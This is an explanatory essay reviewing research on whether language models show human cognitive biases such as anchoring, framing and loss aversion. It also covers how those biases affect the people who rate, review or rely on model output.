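# Human cognitive biases in language models and their effect on human oversight

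## What a cognitive bias is and how people oversee language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability or the requirement that logically equivalent questions get the same answer. Psychologists have catalogued these biases in people for more than half a century, and one popular chart lists 188 of them. Researchers have recently begun to run the same kinds of test on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The results matter to the people who oversee these models by rating, checking or acting on their output. Human biases might make a model easier to supervise, because people know what to look for, or harder, because the supervisor has the same biases.

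Bias differs from ordinary inaccuracy because it is systematic. A thermometer that reads a degree high one day and a degree low the next is imprecise, while one that always reads a degree high is biased. A reading is "high" only relative to the true temperature. The philosopher Thomas Kelly generalizes this point in his book *Bias*, where he treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin, and a biased referee departs from the norm of impartiality.

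For judgement, the standard can be a calculated answer. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the cognitive bias of a language model as a systematic and reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where a researcher can compute that answer. Many questions have no computable answer, such as what share of a budget to spend on advertising. For these, researchers check whether the model's reply stays the same when they change a detail that has no bearing on the question. This is a weaker test, because consistent judgements can still be wrong. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example of a gambler who thinks tails more likely after each run of heads, and who can be wrong about coins even if his probabilities are perfectly consistent with each other.

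### The biases and the experiments behind them

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number seen beforehand, even when that number is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, asked whether the number it landed on was higher or lower than the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and then asked them to estimate that percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw the wheel land on 10, and 45 among those who saw it land on 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

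A framing effect occurs when a choice changes only because the same facts are worded differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 lives for certain and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same programmes described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22 percent chose the certain option. This reversal is inconsistent, because rational preferences should not reverse when only the wording changes.

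Loss aversion means that people give more weight to losing something than to gaining the same thing, by a ratio of about two to one for small and moderate sums of money. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment with 77 students and coffee mugs. The experimenters gave mugs to one group and asked what price they would sell them for; the median was $7.12. Another group had no mugs and chose between a mug and the cash at each price; their median was $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or the money, but only the sellers had to give something up.

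Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Wason told them whether each set fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Students who guessed "increasing by two" tended to try sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both their guess and the true rule, so every reply seemed to support their guess. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule, while 22 were wrong.

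Base-rate neglect is the failure to account for how common something is when judging a single case. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. When asked about a member of the group they knew nothing about, subjects correctly put the probability that the person was an engineer at .7 or .3, respectively. They then read a sketch of "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability and no children, which the experimenters had written to carry no information about his profession. Both sets of subjects now put the probability at .5. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the sketch should have left their answers at .7 and .3.

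Two other biases often appear in tests of models. The availability heuristic is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in.

### Giving the test to a model

Tversky and Kahneman gave each version of a problem to a different group, because a person who has seen one version may remember it when answering the other. Researchers can give both versions to the same model in separate calls, so that neither call includes the other version or the model's answer to it.

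Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests this way, covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. Every test is a pair of prompts. In one anchoring test, the neutral prompt casts the model as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The model chooses from eleven allocation levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The biased prompt is identical except that, before the choice, it includes a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The test software supplies that number, and nothing in the scenario supports it.

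In the human experiment, Tversky and Kahneman's subjects watched the wheel spin and could see that the number was arbitrary. The model can't see this, and a sensible reader might take a question about 87% as a hint that someone in the company has a similar figure in mind. Some of what the test counts as bias could therefore be a reasonable reading of the prompt. The same applies to many anchoring tests that omit the source of the number.

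In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper and colleagues (2025) generated variations of 220 scenarios written by psychologists and collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. New scenarios are safer tests than the famous problems because the solutions to the famous ones are all over the internet, and a model may answer correctly just by recalling them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors on famous problems that earlier studies reported.

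A model's answer can also differ from one call to the next, because the program picks each piece of text from a range of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Malberg and colleagues set it to zero, which removes most of the variation, and took one answer per prompt. They also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, since models tend to favour options because of their position in a list. Kraishan (*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, 2026) drew 30 items from their collection, five for each of six biases, and gave each version to a model ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Averaging ten answers can reveal a small shift in a model's leanings that a single answer would not show.

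Kraishan turns the two averages into a bias score:

s = k(mean biased answer − mean neutral answer)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the answer scale, so n − 1 is the furthest an answer can move. The factor k is +1 or −1, fixed in advance for each item so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction, the direction in which the biasing feature moves most people. Suppose that in the budget item the mean answer is option 5 (40%) on the neutral prompt and option 7 (60%) on the biased one. The scale has eleven points and k is +1, so s = (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2, a shift of a fifth of the scale toward the anchor. If the mean had instead fallen from option 5 to option 3, the score would be −0.2, and the model would be just as sensitive to the irrelevant number but biased in the opposite direction.

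A model that scores +0.3 on one item and −0.3 on another averages zero even though both prompts swayed it, so Kraishan reports the absolute size of the shift alongside the signed score. A score of zero shows only that the irrelevant feature did not change the model's answer, and an answer of 40% may still be a foolish budget. Studies also calculate scores differently. Malberg and colleagues usually divide the shift by the larger of the two answers rather than by the length of the scale, so a move from 5 to 7 would score about 0.29.

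Base-rate neglect fits this scheme only with some adjustment. If one prompt describes 70 engineers and the other 30, the answers should differ, and a model that gives the same answer to both is making the error. The researcher needs Bayes' rule to calculate how large the difference should be.

### How developers train the models

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of mostly human writing. In post-training, also called finetuning, developers make the model usable by training it further on instructions paired with good answers, human ratings of its own answers, and tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems and code. A bias could enter at either stage. Both stages appear in the title of a 2025 study of where biases originate, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

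Reasoning models learn in post-training to write out their working before giving a final answer. Users can often request a limit on the length of this working, measured in tokens, the short chunks into which a model divides text. These models matter here because psychologists commonly attribute anchoring and framing effects in people to fast, intuitive judgement, and hold that slower deliberation can override it. If a model's working functions like human deliberation, more of it should reduce bias.

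### Three oversight jobs

Human ratings are a form of oversight. Usually, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. One rater's mistake has little effect among thousands of ratings, but a mistake that most raters share forms a consistent pattern in the data, and training will reproduce it in a model that may serve millions of people.

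Later, reviewers check the model's finished work, such as software or a summary of a patient's records, for faults before anyone relies on it. They seldom have time to redo the whole task, so finding the faults depends heavily on where they choose to look. Some reviewers use an LLM judge for part of the checking. This is a second language model that scores the work of the first, and it may have biases of its own.

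In the remaining job, the person makes a decision and the model only advises. A doctor asks for a likely diagnosis, or a manager for a forecast, and then decides how much weight to give the answer. Kraishan observes that reasoning models are already used for this kind of decision support, where the questions involve estimates and trade-offs rather than mathematics problems with a checkable solution. If the manager sees the model's forecast before making one, that forecast is an anchor. This is separate from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it.

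### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether models acquire human biases. Malberg and colleagues think they probably do, because models learn from text, instructions and ratings that people produce. Most of the biases they measured went in the same direction as people's. Kraishan tested newer models on items from the same collection, found a clear human-like shift only for anchoring, and calls the usual list of human biases "the wrong checklist" for auditing these systems. Both find that models respond to features they should ignore. They disagree about the direction of the response and, more fundamentally, about what training does to a model's judgement.

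The other dispute is about what human-like errors would mean for the overseer. According to the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people's shortcuts lead to "systematic and predictable errors", and a reviewer can look for errors that are predictable. For example, a model might estimate the cost of a building from a file that contains a contractor's inflated first quote. A reviewer who knows about anchoring can find the quote, delete it and run the estimate again. But a reviewer who has read the same file has the same number in mind, so an estimate skewed toward it will look about right. This dispute also depends partly on the first. If models err in the opposite direction from people, a reviewer's knowledge of human error is a poor guide to the model's mistakes, but the reviewer and the model would be less likely to make the same mistake.

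## The view that models inherit human biases

The argument that models inherit human biases starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human writing. People's errors of judgement appear in what they write, so a model that predicts their text well will reproduce those errors along with their grammar and facts. Human raters then score the model's answers, and they have the same weaknesses as the writers.

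### The argument from text and ratings

Resnik (2024) makes this argument in detail in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*. He discusses harmful social biases, such as stereotypes about gender and race, and does not cover anchoring or framing. But his reasoning is about the training objective, and it applies to any pattern in human text.

Formally, a language is a probability distribution over strings of words, and a language model is a second distribution that should approximate the first. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy:

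H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p(w) is the probability of the string w in human writing and q(w) is the probability the model gives it. H(p) depends only on the writing, so training can't change it. The relative entropy D(p‖q) measures how much the two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible score only by matching human writing exactly, including its errors.

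Suppose 75 of every 100 doctors who write about an operation recommend it when it is described as having "a 90 percent survival rate", but only 50 do when the same operation is described as having "a 10 percent mortality rate". A model trained perfectly on their writing would recommend the operation with probability 0.75 after the first wording and 0.50 after the second. The model would then show a framing effect of 25 percentage points, and removing it would make the model predict the doctors' writing less accurately.

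Resnik thinks it "would be shocking" if models this good at predicting text had not captured important parts of the thinking behind it, although a model could in principle predict text without reproducing any of that thinking. The thinking includes prejudice and error as well as knowledge, and the training objective gives the model no way to separate them. Resnik's example is the word "nurse". Working in healthcare is part of the word's meaning. In present-day America, a nurse is also statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a guest who assumed from this that a woman in a dress was a nurse would be stereotyping her. The model receives both facts as patterns in which words occur near which others. The same would hold for judgement. Some writers use an earlier price sensibly when they make an estimate and others let it mislead them, but predicting their words gives a model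 no basis for treating the two differently.

Carrying the argument over to cognitive bias takes some care with definitions. Resnik first defines a system as biased to the degree that its output ignores its input. By that definition anchoring would be the opposite of a bias, since an anchored model pays attention to something it should ignore. A refined definition later in the paper fits better: harmful bias is the extent to which the output depends on information that one ought not to use. To measure it, a researcher would compare the model's answers with that information present and with it removed, which is what a pair of biased and neutral prompts does. (Resnik's printed formula takes the inverse of the difference, and so gives the largest bias where the information made no difference at all. The wording of the definition calls for the difference itself.)

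Resnik doubts that developers can remove these errors in post-training, partly because of who does the rating. A fairly small group of people rates the answers, following the developer's instructions, so human feedback replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of far fewer raters. Raters who are more impressed by "90 percent survival" will reward answers that emphasise it. Developers also penalise the model for straying from its pretrained version, because without the penalty it can drift into gibberish that happens to earn high scores. The penalty preserves the pretrained model's errors along with its skills.

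Resnik admits that none of this proves that models fail to separate errors from facts. A model can often explain the difference when asked, but Resnik gives such answers little weight. Resnik cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found models that described African Americans favourably while still showing prejudice against their dialect. The argument about raters has a more serious gap, at least for cognitive bias, because it covers only part of current post-training. A program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right is not affected by framing. The more a developer relies on such checks, the less the model's final training depends on human judgement, although the pretrained model is still a model of human text.

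### Biases before and after instruction tuning

The first evidence came from models that had only been pretrained. In 2022, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 tests from cognitive psychology, and later researchers cite their results as a sign that human-like biases are already present after pretraining. The results did not show how post-training affects those biases.

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models with versions that developers had tuned on instructions and, in one case, also on human feedback. They looked for three human biases. The decoy effect is a shift toward one of two products when the seller adds a third that is clearly worse than that one. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a certain outcome. Most people prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain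 $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Both chances are four times higher in the second choice, so a consistent chooser would not switch. Belief bias is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

For each bias, the researchers generated hundreds of prompts with and without the biasing feature. Their score is the share of biased prompts on which the model chose the expected option, minus the share of neutral prompts on which it did so. For belief bias, the neutral prompts used made-up words, and the score is the gain in correct answers when the believability of the conclusion favored the correct answer.

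| Bias | GPT-3, pretrained | GPT-3.5, tuned | T5, pretrained | Flan-T5, tuned | Mistral, pretrained | Mistral-Instruct, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The GPT-3.5 version in the table (text-davinci-003) was trained on human feedback. An earlier version, for which the researchers list only instruction tuning, scored 0.24 on the certainty effect and 0.19 and 0.55 on the two belief measures, so feedback may have added to the bias. OpenAI never published the full details of either model, and the two may differ in other ways. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are easier to interpret because tuning was the known difference, but the rise from T5 to Flan-T5 on the certainty effect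 was not statistically significant.

The decoy results were less clear, and the negative scores are weak evidence of how the models weigh alternatives. Pretrained GPT-3 had negative scores because it picked the last option almost every time. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 when the decoy was meant to favour the more expensive product, because it already chose that product nearly always and adding an even more expensive decoy could only reduce how often it did.

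A score near zero is just as hard to interpret. A question's wording can't sway a model that doesn't follow the question, and pretrained models often don't. They tended to reply with further questions, so the researchers had to infer their answers from the probabilities of the options. Among the GPT models before GPT-4, those that were more accurate on the logic problems were also more biased on them. When the researchers added a few unrelated examples to the prompt to show the expected format, the pretrained Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The bias therefore seems to have been present in that model before tuning, but to have shown up only when the prompt made the format clear. The other pretrained models' scores stayed close to zero.

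### Swapping the instruction data

Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky tested in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* whether tuning creates a bias or only brings out one that is already there. If tuning creates it, two different pretrained models should become alike in their biases when developers tune them on the same data; otherwise they should stay different.

The researchers needed models with public training data whose biases differed in direction, and chose T5 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. T5 had been tuned on Flan, a large collection of language tasks, and OLMo on Tulu-2, a smaller set of dialogues. Tuning had raised T5's scores on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments to 0.17 and 0.50, and had lowered OLMo's from about zero to −0.13 and −0.32.

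The researchers first measured how much bias scores depend on chance. They tuned each model on its own data three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added parameters. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more than scores on a standard test of knowledge. Averaging over the three seeds recovered a good part of the original models' patterns, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A single tuned model is therefore weak evidence about any one bias, but most studies of bias test only one version of each model.

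The researchers then swapped the instruction data, tuning T5 on OLMo's and OLMo on T5's, again with three seeds each. This gave four combinations of model and data. They scored each tuned model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' collection, and treated the scores as coordinates, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They then tested whether the models grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data. One measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each member lies much nearer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. With separate coordinates for individual scenarios, the scores were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006. A clustering algorithm with no information about the models' training sorted them into two groups that matched the division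 by pretrained model with two exceptions.

The ranking is clear, but 0.104 is a low score. The groups overlap a good deal, and most of the variation between models comes from something else. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and a tuned model could carry over the effects of any of these. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the analysis on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Those two models are the same size, which makes the pretraining text a likelier cause there. To save money, the researchers tuned only a limited set of added parameters in the main experiment and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Lighter tuning might leave more of the pretrained model intact. They did not test the human ratings on which half of Resnik's argument rests.

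The OLMo results are a larger problem for the inheritance view. Most of the OLMo-based models kept their negative scores on the certainty effect and belief bias after the swap, so the bias that followed the pretrained model was in the opposite direction to the human one. The experiment supports the claim that these biases originate in pretraining, but not that they originate in human error.

The two studies are compatible, because tuning can change how strongly a bias shows even if pretraining has more influence on the overall pattern. Work on anchoring suggests one way this might happen. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments by Owusu and Feldman (2026), who found that susceptibility to an anchor depends on post-training and on the model's confidence. Confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence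 remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Post-training that makes a model put more of its probability on a single answer could therefore weaken anchoring, even if none of the training examples involve anchors. Post-training that spreads probability across more answers could strengthen it.

### Evidence from behaviour

Most of the support for inheritance comes from simpler studies that give models the psychologists' tests and count the errors. The largest, *The Bias is in the Details* by Knipper and colleagues, tested 45 models on eight biases. Every model gave biased answers, at average rates from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Rates differed greatly between biases. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer on fewer than 1 percent of the confirmation-bias questions but on 47 percent of those about representativeness, which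 means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

These percentages are not comparable with the bias scores in other studies. Knipper and colleagues counted how often a model chose the answer they had marked as biased, and did not measure a shift from a neutral version of the same question. A model that guessed would choose that answer fairly often. They also had no human group, so the study doesn't show whether people would score higher or lower than 47 percent.

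Some of the answers counted as biased are also defensible. One of the paper's examples of representativeness describes an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other dress trousers and a shirt, and asks which is the therapist. Picking the person in the shirt is reasonable, because clothes are evidence about a person's job and under Bayes' rule that evidence should shift the probabilities. The paper counts this answer as biased on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be the therapist, but answering "could be either" ignores the evidence. If many of the test questions resemble this one, the high rates for representativeness partly reflect sound reasoning.

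The inheritance view doesn't easily explain how bias changes with model size. In the Qwen2.5 series, the rate of biased answers fell from 57 percent in the model with half a billion parameters to 31 percent in the one with 32 billion, and was no lower at 72 billion. Larger models predict human text better, so if bias came straight from predicting text, we would expect it to grow with size. A defender of the view could answer that human text also contains statistics textbooks and warnings about stereotypes, and that larger models learn more from those too. I think this is partly right, but it makes the view much harder to test, because either an increase or a decrease in bias would then fit it.

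*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) was the first study to test language models against doctors. Wang and Redelmeier wrote two versions of each of ten short clinical cases. Both versions gave the same facts, but one was worded to trigger a bias. They gave both to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and told each model to answer as each of 500 imaginary clinicians. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75 percent of answers when the case gave survival statistics and in 12 percent when it gave the equivalent mortality statistics. The gap was 63 points, compared with 34 among physicians. Hindsight had a larger effect, with GPT-4 rating a treatment as inappropriate in 85 percent of answers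 when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well.

The physicians' figure comes from earlier studies with a similar case, so the comparison is loose. The 500 clinicians are also one model answering under 500 descriptions, so their answers are little evidence of how other models would behave. More importantly, the instructions asked GPT-4 to play a doctor. A model that imitates doctors well should imitate their errors, and it might answer differently if asked simply for the best treatment. GPT-4 almost entirely avoided base-rate neglect, the tenth case, and Gemini showed no framing effect on the surgery question. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* tested six models on 1,273 medical licensing questions reworded to include common clinical biases, and GPT-4 stood out for its resilience. Those questions have a correct answer, whereas a recommendation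 about surgery leaves more room for the wording to matter.

Models also show human errors in exaggerated form when they make moral choices. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by doing nothing. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also leaned toward answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Inheritance could explain the preference for inaction, but it can't easily explain the lean toward "no", which the human participants did not share.

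In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (October 2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović found a related preference in newer chatbots. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas, each trading a climate benefit against something else, such as animal welfare or consumer freedom. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave a total of 28,800 answers. They favoured going ahead with a plan in about 70 percent of answers when it was presented as existing, but in only about 34 percent when it was presented as new. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two models released in 2026 showed the same pattern.

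Such agreement between rival companies' products is consistent with a bias that comes from the human text they all learn from, but also with a shared habit of caution from post-training. In one pair of prompts, a chatbot advised against making wind turbines pause during bird migration, and then advised against repealing the pause when it was already policy. Both answers amount to "no", so the leaning toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found could produce them without any attachment to the status quo. There can also be good reasons to keep an existing policy, since repeal has costs and people presumably had reasons for adopting it. The researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) adds that chatbots recommended electric cars more readily to users in Norway, where they are common,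 than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. If the chatbots simply reproduced what people do, their recommendations would have matched the sales.

Few of these studies gave the same questions to people and models at the same time. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) did so in English, Hebrew and Russian, with 507 human responses and 1,521 from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models did better than people on a task that required deducing from a rule, and made human-like errors on tasks that invite a mental shortcut. The errors varied with the language and the model. Models learn from different text in each language, so differences between languages are compatible with inheritance, but the researchers found no predictable pattern in those differences.

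### Similar answers, different causes

All these behavioural studies compare answers, while inheritance is a claim about where the answers come from. Naming a model's error after a human bias can obscure a difference in cause. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* sorts a model's mistakes on medical questions under headings taken from human psychology. Its definition of availability bias includes overestimating the likelihood of a diagnosis because it is probably over-represented in the training data. People make the same error because a diagnosis comes easily to mind. Either cause can lead to a diagnosis of breast cancer in a young woman whose lump is far more likely to be benign, but the remedies might have little in common. A doctor can stop and try to recall other cases, but the equivalent for a model trained on too many articles about cancer isn't obvious.

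Anchoring could arise even from human text that contains no anchoring errors. A number in a prompt can be a reasonable hint about the answer, as with the 87% in the budget question. A model that learned this from ordinary writing would move its estimates toward such numbers. In most conversations it would be right to do so, and it would fail only when the number had been chosen at random, as in a psychology experiment. The bias would then come from human writing without being a copy of a human bias, and a test that measures only the size and direction of the shift could not distinguish it from a copied one.

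Some researchers have therefore begun to look inside the models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how an anchor changes the probabilities that six open models assign to possible answers, using both new and familiar questions. The anchors mostly shifted the probabilities in the same direction as they shift people's answers, though the size of the shift varied greatly between models. Anchoring is therefore not only a matter of how a model words its reply. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* uses attribution patching, which estimates how much each component of the network, and each connection between components, contributes to the effect. The paper also cites earlier work that traced anchoring effects to relatively early layers of the network. Such findings can show where in a model an anchor acts, but researchers can't yet match them with a process in the human mind,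 partly because psychologists don't agree on how anchoring works in people.

Models could often err in the human direction because they learned from human text, even if the mechanisms don't match. Resnik's claim that models capture part of the thinking behind the text is stronger and depends more on matching mechanisms. If true, it would also be more useful, because it would give a reason to expect human-like errors on problems that no psychologist has tried. The most direct test of either claim would be to pretrain the same model on different bodies of text, one of them with fewer errors of judgement, and see whether the biases changed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky considered doing this but decided that it would cost too much.

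## The view that models have a pattern of bias of their own

On the view that models have their own pattern of bias, they share some human biases, lack others and show a few in reverse, rather than simply inheriting the human pattern. This is compatible with models learning from human text, since post-training may still leave them with habits that no person has. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that separate human-like errors from other kinds, which a simple count of mistakes doesn't do.

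### Human errors that came and went

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on 150 new puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One puzzle describes a colony of bats that doubles daily and fills a cave on day 60, then asks when the cave was half full. People are tempted to say day 30, but the right answer is day 59. A group of 455 people also answered samples of the puzzles.

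| | Correct | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. As the models grew, they made the human error more often, until text-davinci-003, whose certainty effect Itzhak and colleagues measured at 0.67, made it more often than people did. The error almost vanished in the ChatGPT models, so better models did not consistently err more like people. On fifty questions that contained a false assumption, such as the wrong location for Barcelona's Sagrada Família, the share of correct answers similarly rose from 18 percent to 74 and then 88 percent.

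The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but that explains only part of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, it still solved 88 percent of the puzzles. Size is also an unlikely cause, since OpenAI built the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT from text-davinci-003. The remaining explanation is the later training, which may have included many similar puzzles. On one type of puzzle, text-davinci-003 improved from 0 to 78 percent correct when the prompt included 30 solved examples. The ChatGPT models' improvement could reflect practice at a kind of puzzle more than better judgement. This is less plausible for the false-assumption questions, which vary much more.

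A model that stops making a human error may still make other kinds of error. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models twelve classic problems of logic and probability, ten times each, and separated typical human errors from other errors. Typical human errors made up 4 percent of GPT-4's answers, and other errors made up 15 percent. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 22 and 44 percent. Google's Bard, for example, correctly worked out that two cards needed turning over but then named only one. Individual models also often gave different answers to the same prompt.

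These results show that the models' errors were mostly not the ones humans make, but they are weak evidence that models have a separate pattern of bias. A bias is a systematic error, which excludes slips in the working and answers that change from one call to the next. Many of these errors may only show that the problems were hard for the models of 2023.

### Preferences and beliefs

A more regular difference appears when researchers separate questions about what to choose from questions about what is true. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) took six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs from the psychology literature and asked twelve models each question 100 times. All twelve models are now old. The main four were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The researchers compared each with a smaller model of the same generation (GPT-4o,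 Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B) and a predecessor (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 2 70B).

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you have received $1,000 and choose between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B never did.

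Bini and colleagues classed an answer as rational if it followed Bayes' rule and expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice. They classed an answer as human-like if it matched the usual human error.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
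| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

As models improved, their answers also changed in opposite directions, becoming more rational on questions about beliefs and more human-like on questions about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. The trend is firmer for beliefs, where both newer and larger models were reliably more rational. On preferences, newer models were reliably more human-like. Larger models gave fewer rational answers about preferences than smaller ones, but the increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

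Bini and colleagues suggest that human ratings pull a model's preferences toward those of the raters, while more data and computing power help it find the right answer where one exists. They did not test either idea. If they are right, inheritance from humans would explain models' preferences well but their beliefs poorly.

Telling the models to be rational helped only a little. An opening sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was only marginally significant. Asking it to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce bias on the three questions tested. Replacing the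 procedure with a summary of human errors to avoid lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. The summary described what people usually choose, and the models may have followed that description and missed the warning.

### Biases in reverse

Kraishan's experiment gives the most direct support for a separate pattern of bias, because its bias score shows when an irrelevant feature pushes a model the opposite way from people. Kraishan tested seven models from four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Over 12,350 calls, the models answered 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases.

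| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

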